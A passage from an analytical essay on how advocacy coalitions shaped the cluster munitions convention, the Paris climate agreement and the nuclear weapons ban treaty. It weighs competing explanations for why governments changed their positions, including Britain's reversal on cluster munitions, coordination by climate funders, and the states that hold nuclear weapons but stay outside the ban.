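| Persuasion | Officials defend the new view in private and keep it once attention fades | Retired generals opposed the weapon, but serving commanders apparently still wanted it |
| Shame | The government moves after exposure, and further where coverage is heavier | Coverage was heavy, but it peaked during the talks, when a decision was due anyway |
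| Being held to one's words | A later decision repeats an earlier promise and goes further than its authors intended | "Unacceptable harm" covered some weapons in 2007 and all of them by May 2008 |
| Rivalry for leadership | The government hurries to announce first and claims credit | Brown made two announcements during the conference |
| Lower cost | A military review, a replacement or a change in the text comes first | Negotiators had largely settled the protection for joint operations before the final announcement |

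The record fits Petrova's explanation best. The government made its promise before the evidence on the M85 came out, and it retreated after that evidence, using the language of the promise. But nobody outside the government knows what Brown privately thought, and a prime minister who had simply become convinced that the weapon was indefensible might have behaved in much the same way.

Britain also changed its position partly because joining the treaty had become less of a sacrifice. By 2009 it was buying the SMArt 155, a German artillery shell that the convention permits. If the army had already chosen this shell by May 2008, giving up the M85 would have been a smaller sacrifice than Browne's arguments implied. By early in the second week, the like-minded governments were also reasonably comfortable with the clause protecting soldiers on joint operations. That clause made the treaty easier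 for Brown to accept at a time when public pressure may have made it difficult to refuse.

France changed its position mainly because it would lose little militarily by giving up most of its cluster munitions. Its officials had asked the defence ministry to review the stockpile during 2007, and the review found that most of the weapons were of limited use. A French-Swedish shell called BONUS could do part of their job. French diplomats then became much more cooperative with the core group and concentrated on protecting BONUS and a missile designed to attack runways. The foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, had also publicly backed the Oslo process, but the review came first and gave the military less to defend.

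Human Rights Watch (2008) claimed a larger role for itself, telling supporters in June that it had countered American pressure on allies and that "as a result" Britain and other NATO members had endorsed the ban. Its claim to have countered American pressure is doubtful, because the allies got most of the protection for joint operations that Washington had asked for. Landmine Action has a stronger claim to have influenced Britain, since the contacts in parliament and the generals' letter can be traced to particular members of its staff.

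Holding a government to its own words, a tactic political scientists call rhetorical entrapment, usually takes much longer. Bower traces 25 years of American landmine policy, during which campaigners and sympathetic politicians repeatedly exploited the gap between what officials said about landmines and what they did. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would adopt almost all of the ban, but it did not join the treaty. Britain fully renounced cluster munitions fifteen months after the Oslo Declaration. It faced a fixed deadline, and one person could overrule the defence ministry.

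### Costs, values and the people who can say no

Busby's *Moral movements and foreign policy* gives a more general account of when governments accept such demands. He compared campaigns on poor countries' debt, climate change, AIDS and the International Criminal Court across the G7 countries, drawing on hundreds of interviews with people involved in making policy. Unlike most studies of these campaigns, the book covers failures as well as successes.

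In Busby's account, the outcome depends mainly on the material cost of the demand, how well the campaign's message fits the country's values, and the number and preferences of what he calls gatekeepers, the officials or politicians who can block a policy. A government will easily accept a low-cost demand that fits its values. When costs and values conflict, the government follows its values if the gatekeepers personally think they matter enough. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Moral Movements and Foreign Policy* (2010) quotes Busby as limiting this claim to "moderately costly actions", so it does not imply that a good argument will persuade a state to give up something it considers vital.

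His account works well for American debt relief. The Jubilee 2000 campaign took its name from the biblical jubilee, a year in which debts are forgiven and slaves freed, held every fiftieth year. Jesse Helms, the conservative senator who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had long opposed foreign aid and could obstruct the funding. In September 2000 the singer Bono met him and explained the idea's biblical origin. Helms said he was "deeply impressed". Bono's story that Helms wept may not be true, but Helms did come to support debt relief. The cost to the United States was modest, the message suited a religious country, and the campaign's envoy could explain it to the gatekeeper in religious terms.

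Japan is harder to explain. It had lent more to the poorest countries than any other G7 government, so it had the most to lose, and an appeal to the Bible meant little to most Japanese voters. On cost and values alone, it should have refused, yet it accepted the debt relief that the G7 agreed in 1999. Its officials may have cared about being seen as good international partners, and Busby can count that as a national value. But then almost any government that gives in to its peers will fit his theory, which makes the theory much harder to test.

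The number of people who can block a treaty helps explain why countries differ. Six of the seven joined the International Criminal Court. The exception was the United States, where a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it. Britain's political system made Brown's reversal much easier. A prime minister with a majority in parliament could overrule the defence secretary's objections, so campaigners needed to win over or corner only one person. They succeeded without persuading the defence ministry, as campaigners had in Canada on landmines.

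Busby is also more cautious about campaigners' influence than campaigners usually are. In the Strauss Center's *Strauss Distinguished Scholar Releases New Book on Moral Movements and Foreign Policy*, he says governments may embrace a cause "despite not because of what campaigners do", and that some will never change however strong the movement is. A campaign with limited money should therefore probably check who can veto its demand, and what that person cares about, before organising another petition.

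### What the coalition gave up

The coalition had gone to Dublin demanding "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes". It won on delays. When Germany, Slovakia and Switzerland proposed transition periods, nearly 60 delegations spoke against the idea, and it failed.

The convention made some concessions on exceptions. It does not count a weapon as a cluster munition if it contains fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices that destroy or deactivate it if it fails. The Monitor identified only three weapons that met all these conditions, including BONUS and the SMArt 155. The ban covered the M85, the M73 and most other cluster munitions in service.

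The coalition's negotiators thought this was a better result than they had hoped for, but many of their campaigners were furious. They had spent months encouraging African and Latin American governments to reject all exemptions, and felt that the negotiators had given away the principle in two days. Richard Moyes, who led on the definition, and Thomas Nash, the coalition's coordinator, met the campaigners the next morning and took their criticism. In *The Role of Middle Power-NGO Coalitions in Global Policy*, Bolton and Nash (2010) later advised NGOs to present a united front. They found that coalitions without military or economic power do best when they reframe the debate, publish credible data, shift the burden of proof, and combine private persuasion with publicity. The British case fits these findings well, although Nash was judging a campaign he had run. It is less like the quiet work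 with ministries that Daws describes, because Landmine Action combined private meetings with polls, press releases and a letter in *The Times*.

The dispute over joint operations was more serious. The draft forbade members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty banned. Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan feared that their soldiers could face prosecution if an American unit beside them fired cluster munitions. The United States stayed away from Dublin but lobbied its allies hard. On 21 May Stephen Mull, a State Department official, claimed that the draft would in effect prevent American ships from joining the treaty's members in disaster relief, because most American units carried cluster munitions.

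The solution was Article 21, which allows members to take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Members may not use the weapon themselves, or expressly ask for its use when they alone choose the munitions. They must also urge non-members to join the convention and do their best to discourage them from using the weapon. Because the United States had bases in Britain, the British government had wanted explicit permission to host foreign forces that kept cluster munitions there. Many delegations objected, and the final text does not mention hosting. The Monitor still lists foreign stockpiles and the transport of cluster munitions across a member's territory among the points the convention leaves unclear.

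On the last afternoon of bargaining, the coalition tried to narrow Article 21. Its representatives met the conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, and the heads of the British and Canadian delegations, and asked for a few wording changes to make clear that the ban on assistance took priority. Canada's Earl Turcotte refused, calling the existing text a "red line". O'Ceallaigh had just come from difficult meetings with the African and Latin American groups and feared that reopening any part of the text would lose the whole treaty. Soon afterwards he reopened it to add the word "strongly" to a clause encouraging countries that had used cluster munitions to help clear them. Lebanon had refused to accept the treaty without that word. This change was possible because Britain, its main opponent, had agreed to it by telephone within two minutes, whereas Canada would not accept changes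 to Article 21.

The coalition called the article the "only stain on the fine fabric of the treaty text". Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, the coalition's main negotiator on the article, complained of "a manipulated process that ended with a bad result", because much of the drafting had taken place in small meetings. Yet he expected the article to make no humanitarian difference, because he did not believe any treaty member would knowingly help another country use the weapon.

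O'Ceallaigh's team was confident by then that it could get a treaty without Britain, so the clause was not strictly necessary. But the team thought that losing Britain would make it harder for other American allies with stockpiles to join. The bargain looks good on stockpiles. Britain destroyed all of its own, and Germany renounced the weapon on the day the conference adopted the text. Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention* quotes a member of the House of Lords, who had campaigned in Dublin, recalling that Brown's decision "opened the door to other countries following suit". The peer was speaking in a June 2025 debate about Article 21, three months after Lithuania had left the convention, and asked the government to urge other members to stay.

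## Coordinated NGO lobbying before the Paris Agreement

The Cluster Munition Coalition struggled to keep its own members behind one position in Dublin. Agreeing on a common position is much harder at the UN climate talks, which admit more than 2,000 NGOs as observers (Guy 2018, *The Role of Sub-state and Non-state Actors in International Climate Processes*). Yet Daws, writing for Together First, says the portal backed by the European Climate Foundation, a funder of climate groups, "coordinated all major NGO climate change lobbying" before the Paris summit of December 2015, in consultation with the UN climate secretariat, which runs the talks. He adds that the portal "has been credited" with last-minute compromises at the summit and with greater ambition. Daws had a reason to like the example, because Together First was about to collect proposals through its own web portal and he saw "direct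 parallels" between the two.

The 196 parties to the UN climate convention adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, according to *The Paris Agreement* (2015), a briefing note from that month. They set a goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C, and each government chooses its own target for cutting emissions. IISD (2015), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, described five-year cycles as central to the deal. Each new national target should be more ambitious than the last, and a joint review called the global stocktake takes place midway through each cycle.

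### Which portal did Daws mean?

Nobody seems to have published an account of a portal that exactly matches Daws's description. The best guide to the candidates is Morena's article *The climate brokers* (2020), reprinted in *The Climatization of Global Politics* (Aykut and Maertens, 2023). Morena, who teaches politics at the University of London Institute in Paris, drew on foundation archives, strategy papers and interviews.

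Two of the candidates come from his article. The first, the International Policies and Politics Initiative (IPPI), was a platform through which large climate funders could "pool and align grant making", as the European Climate Foundation put it at the time. The second is the Climate Briefing Service, which the IPPI team launched in late 2014 to coordinate what NGOs and others were saying. A third is the Global Strategic Communications Council (GSCC), a network of communications specialists that the European Climate Foundation used to host. The European Climate Foundation's *International engagement* describes a fourth, the International Climate Politics Hub. A fifth is the Tree, a service whose weekly forecast Dodds (2015) reposted in *Upcoming climate change related events*.

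| Candidate | Started | What it did | Problem with the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Briefing Service | Late 2014 | Sent briefs to selected groups and held joint strategy sessions | Morena does not list the European Climate Foundation among its backers |
| IPPI | By 2014 | Helped funders plan together | It coordinated funders, and NGOs only through them |
| GSCC | 2012 | Helped NGOs, scientists and businesses reach the media | It dealt with public messages more than lobbying |
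| The Tree | By August 2015 | Circulated lists of coming events | Dodds does not say who ran it |
| International Climate Politics Hub | 2017 | Briefs its members around negotiations | It began after Paris |
| NAZCA | December 2014 | Displays climate pledges by companies, cities and others | It is a public UN register and coordinates no lobbying |

The Climate Briefing Service is the closest match to the project Daws describes. Its purpose and dates fit, and it grew out of an initiative involving the European Climate Foundation. But the match is unconfirmed. Daws was writing in 2019, two years after the foundation launched a similar hub, and he may have merged several of these projects into one.

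### How the coordination worked

The organisers were reacting to the failure of the 2009 summit in Copenhagen. According to Guy, NGOs had raised expectations of a binding deal there but had done too little to change the politics in national capitals. They had also split into "climate justice" and "climate action" coalitions over what rich and poor countries owed. The European Climate Foundation admitted in a 2011 strategy document, which Morena quotes, that its focus on "the technicalities of good policy" had led it to underestimate politics.

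Money for the new effort often passed through intermediaries. On 27 January 2015 the Hewlett Foundation awarded $2 million to ClimateWorks, which it and other American foundations had created in 2008 to coordinate their climate grants. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Foundation* (2015), the grant would establish the Climate Briefing Service and a communications network in China, India and Brazil. The service would supply "critical governmental bodies" with material supporting national emissions targets, so it was intended for governments as well as NGOs. The service's other backers were the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, the Villum and Oak foundations, and Avaaz, an online campaigning organisation.

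Jennifer Morgan of the World Resources Institute, a Washington think tank, and Liz Gallagher led the work on the service. Its "global team" included people from environmental and development NGOs, think tanks, research organisations and foundations. They joined conference calls and workshops, shared information on policy, and set priorities together. Communications specialists trained spokespeople and aligned their messages around the danger of climate change and the economic benefits of acting on it. When the UN's climate science panel released its major report in 2014, they helped it prepare short summaries, press interviews and "rebuttal lines".

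Other groups ran their own channels. The Climate Action Network, a large alliance of NGOs, gave its members a toolkit for the end of the summit, with messages for different audiences, a template press release and talking points. One talking point was that the agreement signalled "the dirty fossil fuel era is ending". Global Call for Climate Action, where Wiese was a project director, connected bloggers with its partner organisations' work. With so many channels, any one portal is unlikely to have coordinated "all major" lobbying.

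The campaign's largest public event also began outside its centre. A few activists wanted street marches during the UN climate summit in New York in September 2014, but the major NGOs doubted their value because governments would take no decisions at the summit. Jacobs (2016), in *High pressure for low emissions*, recounts that two newer groups, 350.org and Avaaz, took up the idea with community organisations in New York. The big NGOs joined later, and 400,000 people marched in the city. Guy says the march effectively started the public countdown to Paris.

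Daws is right that NGOs had close contact with the secretariat. Aronczyk (2023), in *From Crisis to Opportunity*, quotes research describing a well-connected group of diplomats, NGOs, foundations and communications experts "in close contact with the UNFCCC", the UN climate convention. Guy says NGOs worked closely with the secretariat, the UN Secretary-General's office and the French and Peruvian hosts on the NAZCA register and on a programme that brought cities and companies into the process. This work supported the parts of the summit where cities and companies made pledges. Guy does not describe the secretariat discussing which governments NGOs should lobby or what they should say. Such discussions would have been awkward for officials who are supposed to serve every member state.

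The French side and the foundations thought alike about publicity. Laurence Tubiana, France's lead negotiator, said days after the summit that "the agreement has to be a self-realizing prophecy". She meant that investors and governments would act on the deal if they expected everyone else to, so its public interpretation mattered as much as its text. Tubiana later became head of the European Climate Foundation.

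### Did the funders narrow what NGOs asked for?

Morena argues that the foundations spent years adapting the climate talks to American politics. The US Senate had refused to accept the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets only for rich countries. In the 2000s the foundations stopped trying to change the American position and promoted an agreement that Washington could accept, in which every country would choose its own target. Before Copenhagen, a foundation-backed effort called Project Catalyst gathered about 150 negotiators, officials, executives and experts from more than 30 countries. It also worked with the consultancy McKinsey to help twelve developing countries draw up plans for growth with lower emissions. IPPI continued this work and, in Morena's account, presented an agreement based on self-chosen targets as the only viable one.

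The climate funders accepted weaker obligations to get the United States, the largest historical emitter, into the agreement. This bargain brought the United States in, though it has since left twice. The core groups in the landmine and cluster munition campaigns made the opposite choice, writing strong rules and accepting that the United States would stay outside.

The funders could shape NGOs' demands because there were so few of them. One estimate for 2012 put philanthropic spending on cutting emissions at 350 to 450 million dollars, and five foundations supplied about 70 per cent of it. Four of the five backed IPPI. An NGO representative told Morena that by "monopolising the funding streams" IPPI made it very difficult for people with different ideas to get money. Another said it "sucked the aim out of NGOs and civil society".

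Some of the pressure fell on others who wanted climate action. A month before the summit, the Climate Briefing Service circulated a paper on who could undermine a strong agreement. It included "climate idealists", meaning governments and groups frustrated that the talks fell short of the emissions cuts needed. Morena concludes that IPPI and its allies considered these idealists as dangerous as climate deniers, because the idealists drew attention to America's historical responsibility and could derail the deal. He also reports that when the British climate scientist Kevin Anderson planned to criticise the agreement at a press conference in Paris, people tried to persuade the organisers not to let him speak. Anderson later wrote of a "fear of reprisals and reduced funding" among scientists.

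This evidence shows that the money was concentrated and that some people resented it. It is weaker evidence that funders changed what NGOs asked for. Morena's interviewees are anonymous, and he does not name an organisation that dropped a demand to keep a grant. NGOs also had another reason to stop insisting on binding targets, because the Senate had already shown that it would reject them. Still, an NGO that dropped a demand to please a funder would be unlikely to write it down, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that funders had no influence.

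The foundations' defenders argue that coordination works. Tom Brookes, the GSCC's founder, says in the interview *We will not win because we are right* (Saelens, 2024) that campaigners will win "because we are organized". He says his network deliberately stays invisible, amplifying other people's voices and taking no credit. Guy argues that NGOs' disunity in Copenhagen contributed to the clash between governments, and that their more unified message in Paris made it harder for countries to block progress. Guy adds that NGOs in Paris supported vulnerable countries' demands for finance and for recognition of the damage they were suffering. American governments had opposed large transfers to poorer countries since the early years of the talks, so the NGOs had not limited their demands to what the United States favored.

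Neither man really answers the complaint about who chose the common message. Brookes concedes that short-term grants can make organisations compete for money when they should be collaborating. His preference for invisibility makes it much harder for outsiders to check what the network achieved.

### The Marshall Islands and the High Ambition Coalition

Two of the agreement's most ambitious provisions, pursuing efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C and reaching net-zero emissions in the second half of the century, went well beyond what the United States and China had been offering. Net zero means that forests, oceans or machines remove as much greenhouse gas as people still emit.

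The countries most exposed to climate change demanded a 1.5°C limit in Paris. According to Jacobs, the 43 members of the Climate Vulnerable Forum and the older groups of small island, African and least developed states said they would not sign without it. They also demanded the net zero goal, help with the losses they were already suffering, and finance that would rise from a floor of 100 billion dollars a year in 2020. These threats mattered because the talks ran by consensus. A small country can rarely risk blocking an agreement alone, but in Paris dozens threatened to do so together. They were also asking for more action, which made it awkward to punish them in public.

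The vulnerable countries reached agreement first with Latin American states and the European Union, and then with the United States. Their common platform included five-yearly targets and a single system for measuring and reporting emissions. They called themselves the High Ambition Coalition and challenged other governments to join, and Canada and Brazil eventually did. The Marshall Islands, a low-lying Pacific state, helped to coordinate the group, and the country's foreign minister, Tony de Brum, was the group's public face. A negotiator from the Philippines described the result as small countries moving large ones.

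NGOs supported the coalition from outside. Jacobs mentions the Climate Action Network and a looser group that Jennifer Morgan led. Morgan had also helped to launch the Climate Briefing Service, so at least one person was involved in both the coordinated lobbying and the government coalition. But the vulnerable states already had their own reasons to want 1.5°C, so NGOs more plausibly helped by publicising the demand and making it embarrassing to refuse. The vulnerable states won only part of what they wanted, since 1.5°C entered the text as an aspiration alongside the looser limit.

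The net zero goal is easier to trace to campaigners. In early 2013 Farhana Yamin, a London lawyer and experienced negotiator, proposed making it central to the agreement. Few people in the climate movement thought governments would accept it. She founded a small NGO, Track 0, to promote the idea, and scientists, business groups and larger NGOs took it up. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, signalled her support, and Avaaz gathered three million signatures on a petition. In June 2015 the G7 leaders, meeting in Bavaria, agreed that emissions should stop by the end of the century, and six months later the Paris negotiators adopted a stricter version.

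This sequence fits the smart coalition model well because it had a specific proposal, a sympathetic head of government and a campaign timed for a meeting she was hosting. But it began almost two years before the Climate Briefing Service existed, so the idea cannot have come from the service. Jacobs overstates the campaigners' influence when he says they "effectively forced" governments into the whole agreement. He himself concedes that governments may decide how far to respond when their targets fall short. A collective goal for the second half of the century also required nothing specific of any leader in office in 2015, even if the World Court's 2025 opinion has since made such goals harder to ignore.

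### What else could explain the agreement

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced joint positions on climate change in November 2014 and September 2015. The first came two months before Hewlett made its grant for the briefing service, so the service is very unlikely to have caused it. Jacobs attributes American cooperation to Obama's wish to make a climate agreement part of his legacy. Once the two largest emitters were cooperating, other governments had much less reason to expect another failure like Copenhagen. But the announcements also made many campaigners fear a weak deal, because neither country wanted binding rules. Cooperation between the two countries helps explain why governments reached an agreement, but not why it included the 1.5°C goal.

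Voluntary targets explain much of the universal support, because a government that writes its own target can join without accepting anything it had not already decided to do. The funders had promoted this design since before Copenhagen, but so had the United States, the most powerful state in the negotiations. The outcome is therefore very weak evidence of the funders' influence. Governments had also agreed in Durban in 2011 that the new deal would apply to all parties, and IISD treats finishing that deal as their task in Paris.

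Solar and wind power were also much cheaper by 2015 than at the time of Copenhagen, which made targets easier to promise. Campaigners helped spread the economic case. The Global Commission on the Economy and Climate argued in September 2014 that cutting emissions could produce better growth, and the heads of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund soon said much the same. But the British, Norwegian and Swedish governments had helped set up that commission, so this was partly governments persuading other governments.

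French diplomacy is the main rival explanation for the last-minute compromises. The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, presided over the summit, and his team controlled the draft, much as Philippe Kirsch had in Rome. Earsom and Delreux, in *One big conversation*, study how the European Union also pursued the negotiations through several forums at once, including the G20. Guy gives Daws some support, saying that NGOs acted as "fixers" in the final stretch by working out what different countries could accept and preparing the way for compromise proposals. That is believable, since people who talk to many delegations learn things that the delegations do not know about each other. But neither Guy nor Daws names a compromise that NGOs arranged, whereas the accounts of Rome and Dublin often record who proposed which words.

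The coordinated network more plausibly influenced the five-year cycles. In 2014 a consortium of experts, supported by IPPI and run by the World Resources Institute, published proposals for a long-term goal on emissions, targets renewed every five years, and strong reporting rules. All three are in the agreement. The match suggests influence, but think tanks in Beijing, New Delhi and Paris were holding similar consultations. They were also asking governments what they would accept, so governments influenced the experts too.

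The claim about national targets is the hardest to support, although it matters most for emissions. Larry Kramer, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, said the world had been on track for 5 to 6°C of warming in 2007 and was later heading for 2.7 to 3.2°C, given what countries had done and pledged. He called the foundations "one of the most successful philanthropic movements in history". The ClimateWorks Foundation's *Amplifying Climate Philanthropy* (2020) describes a smaller drop, from more than 4°C to roughly 3°C over a decade, and credits governments and companies as well as foundations. The publisher of Morena's *The Price of Climate Action* writes that "many credit" foundations with helping to lay the basis for Paris. Daws uses a very similar phrase, and neither names the people giving the credit.

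Supporting Kramer's claim would require evidence that a particular government raised its target after receiving the network's material, and that cheaper energy or American pressure would not have had the same effect. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation paid for a study that might have shown this. It hired the consultancy Itad to evaluate its climate work from November 2014 to June 2016, including a "Global Political and Communications Hub" that sounds much like the briefing service. Itad's *Evaluation of the Children's Investment Fund Foundation's (CIFF) Contribution* (2014) lists suitable methods, including interviews, case studies and process tracing, which tests each step between a cause and its supposed effect. Itad's public summary does not include the findings.

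## When the states that hold the danger stay outside

Unlike the foundations behind the Paris Agreement, campaigners for a ban on nuclear weapons did not soften their demands to bring the United States in. Their treaty bans the weapons outright, and none of the nine states that possess them has signed or joined it. According to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), 101 countries have joined or are in the process of joining. That is slightly more than half of those eligible.

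### What a count of members leaves out

A treaty's direct effect depends on how much of the danger its members control and how much membership changes their behavior, neither of which can be inferred from the number of members.

Suppose 20 states each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, independently of one another. The chance that none does is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent, so the chance of a disaster is about 33 per cent. If 17 join a treaty and become perfectly safe, only the three outsiders can still cause one, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6 per cent.

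Now suppose that the 17 states that join were harmless from the start and the three outsiders carried all the risk, at about 12.6 per cent each. The total risk is again 33 per cent, and it stays at 33 per cent after the 17 join.

| Situation | Yearly risk from each state | Chance of a disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty, risk spread evenly | 2% from all 20 | 33% |
| 17 join and become safe | 2% from the three outsiders | 6% |
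| 17 join but only halve their risk | 1% from the 17, 2% from the outsiders | 21% |
| 17 join, but only the outsiders were ever dangerous | 12.6% from the three outsiders | 33%, as before |

In the last case, if one outsider halved its own risk without joining any treaty, the total would fall to about 28 per cent, a larger reduction than the 17 accessions achieved. Holdout states, such as these three, stay outside a treaty although their conduct matters to its aim.

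The calculation is crude because it treats the risks as independent, although a nuclear war usually needs two sides, and because it leaves out any influence a treaty may have on states that never join. But in its direct effects, the nuclear ban is close to the bottom row. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), five states keep nuclear weapons and undertake to negotiate disarmament, while all other members promise never to acquire them. Nearly all the ban's members had made that promise long before. South Africa, which presided over the ban's first review conference, once had nuclear weapons but dismantled them around 1990.

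Regional figures can mislead in the same way. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) classes 33 of Asia's 45 states, or 73 per cent, as parties, signatories or other supporters of the treaty. The other twelve include all five of the region's nuclear-armed states (China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan).

Campaigners nevertheless emphasise how many states have signed or ratified the treaty. When the total reached 99 in September 2025, Melissa Parke, who runs the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), said the nuclear-armed states had "no excuse to continue to defy the majority" (*UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board*, The Astana Times). Her colleagues Sanders-Zakre and Shelden (2026) calculate in *One Year In* that 50.3 per cent of eligible states had signed or ratified, and argue that President Trump's policies "have only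 increased nuclear risks". The risks can grow even with a majority on board, because the states in that majority do not control the weapons.

The total also includes governments the treaty does not yet bind. Tonga became the hundredth country on the list, and The Simons Foundation Canada's *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty* divides the hundred into 75 parties and 25 states that had only signed. Gabon signed in September 2026.

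### How the ban came about

The smart coalition was about as effective at producing a treaty on nuclear weapons as it had been on landmines. Governments and campaigners again shifted the discussion from military balance to what the weapons do to people. Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013. Mexico hosted the second in Nayarit in February 2014, and its chair closed by calling for a new binding instrument.

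Austria held the third conference in Vienna that December and ended it with a pledge in its own name, which other governments could endorse. This avoided the need for an agreed text that a reluctant state could weaken. More than 120 governments eventually endorsed the pledge. Fihn (2022), who ran ICAN at the time, recalled in *Address to the opening session of the First Meeting of States Parties* that these governments called for measures to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Human Rights Now, a Japanese NGO, regards the three conferences as the events that ultimately led to the negotiations.

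In October 2016 Austria, Mexico and four other sponsors asked the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a mandate to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, and the committee approved it by 123 votes to 38. North Korea voted in favour but took no part in the talks, and eleven months after the vote it carried out its largest nuclear test. Its example suggests that a vote for a mandate is weak evidence of political will.

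Delegates adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017, by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, which attended largely because its parliament wanted it to, voted against, and Singapore abstained. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025).

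According to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, members may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons. They also may not use the weapons, threaten to use them, host another state's, or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. A nuclear-armed state can join before it disarms, but it must take its weapons out of operation at once. Within 60 days it must submit a plan for their "verified and irreversible elimination", according to the treaty text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, reports that members later set a ten-year limit for destroying the weapons, with up to five more years if unexpected difficulties arise. No state has yet joined under these rules.

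The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They also agreed to create an international mechanism to help people harmed by the use and testing of nuclear weapons, but put off setting up a trust fund to pay for it. If the money comes, this help will benefit people directly without depending on any holdout state. In the declaration, members attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Deterrence is the idea that a state prevents attack by threatening to retaliate. Members could all agree on this wording because no nuclear-armed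 state belongs to the treaty.

### The governments that moved back

Norway led the process at first and then opposed it. A Conservative-led government replaced the Labour-led one seven months after the Oslo conference. In 2016 Norway voted against starting negotiations, and it stayed away from them the following year. The election explains the timing of the shift, but Labour did not sign the treaty after returning to power in 2021 either. Norway attended the members' first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, only as an observer. Espen Barth Eide, a sympathetic minister who had hosted the Oslo conference, returned as foreign minister in October 2023, and Norway still did not join. Both parties put Norway's commitment to NATO first, and the American-led alliance counts nuclear weapons as part of its defence.

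Sweden, which was not in NATO in 2017, went further and voted for the treaty. The US defence secretary, James Mattis, reportedly warned his Swedish counterpart that signing could damage military cooperation between the two countries. In January 2019 a government inquiry advised against joining, and that July the foreign minister, Margot Wallström, announced that Sweden would not sign the treaty as it stood. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sweden applied to join NATO, and it became a member in 2024. The invasion made Sweden much less likely to sign the treaty, but it cannot explain the 2019 decision, which came three years earlier.

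Spain is the most recent disappointment. On 17 September 2026, ICAN announced in *Will Spain vote to join the TPNW on Tuesday* that "all the conditions are in place" for the first accession by a NATO state. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez had promised in 2018 to sign, and in February 2026 had called nuclear deterrence "a roulette". ICAN's own poll put public support at 80 per cent. Sumar, the junior coalition partner, tabled a parliamentary motion asking the government to advance accession. Five days after ICAN's announcement, Sánchez's Socialists abstained and the motion failed. They said they shared the aim of disarmament but wanted to coordinate with Spain's NATO allies, according to Público's *La abstención del PSOE impide que el Congreso apruebe la propuesta* (2026). The treaty then became an issue in the campaign for the 29 November general election. In *Carlos Umaña, director de la Alianza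 por el Desarme Nuclear*, Moreno Mena (2026) quotes a leading Spanish-speaking campaigner who was not sure that Spain would sign.

Sánchez had made a public promise, as Gordon Brown had on cluster munitions, and campaigners tried to hold him to it in much the same way. But keeping it would have meant renouncing the nuclear protection that Spain's allies regard as central to their common defence, whereas Brown had to give up a weapon his army could replace.

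A government allied with a nuclear power can still join the ban. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a military alliance led by Russia, yet Kazakhstan has ratified the ban and Kyrgyzstan has signed it. The Philippines and Thailand, which have defence ties with the United States, are parties to it. But none of the four takes part in the kind of joint nuclear planning that NATO members do.

### Can a treaty influence states that never join?

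Supporters of the ban know that the nuclear-armed states will not sign it soon. They argue that it will influence those states indirectly, by making the weapons shameful, deterring investors, changing allies' policies, mobilising voters or prompting partial concessions.

The case for stigma starts from the earlier treaties, with Petrova arguing that new norms can take off because great powers oppose them, not merely despite their opposition. The United States has opposed the nuclear ban energetically. It urged its NATO allies to vote against the negotiations in 2016, and in 2020 it asked governments that had ratified the treaty to withdraw. Few governments would go to that trouble over something they considered irrelevant. But the United States was worried mainly about what its allies might do, so its lobbying is poor evidence that stigma would change its own policy.

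The treaty may have influenced what leaders say. In June 2022 its members condemned all nuclear threats. That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes several nuclear-armed states, declared that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Campaigners point to the similarity between the two statements. But Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine that year could also explain the G20 declaration, since they gave the other G20 members plenty of reason to object even without the treaty.

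The behaviour of nuclear-armed states since 2017 is less encouraging. China has more than doubled its arsenal. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, as Democracy Now! notes. In December 2026, the ban's members expressed alarm at the modernisation of arsenals and the growing reliance on deterrence. Nothing in the nuclear-armed states' conduct suggests that the ban has restrained them, though they might have behaved even worse without it.

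The evidence on investors is limited. Norway's sovereign wealth fund began excluding companies that make key parts for nuclear weapons in the mid-2000s, more than a decade before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it. The treaty is more likely to have influenced the Dutch pension fund ABP, which announced in January 2018, six months after delegates adopted the ban, that it would sell its shares in such companies. But another investor can buy the shares, and the companies' main customers are governments that pay for their arsenals out of taxes. Better evidence that divestment has an effect would be a company that gave up nuclear work, or a weapons programme that ran late, because capital had become scarce.

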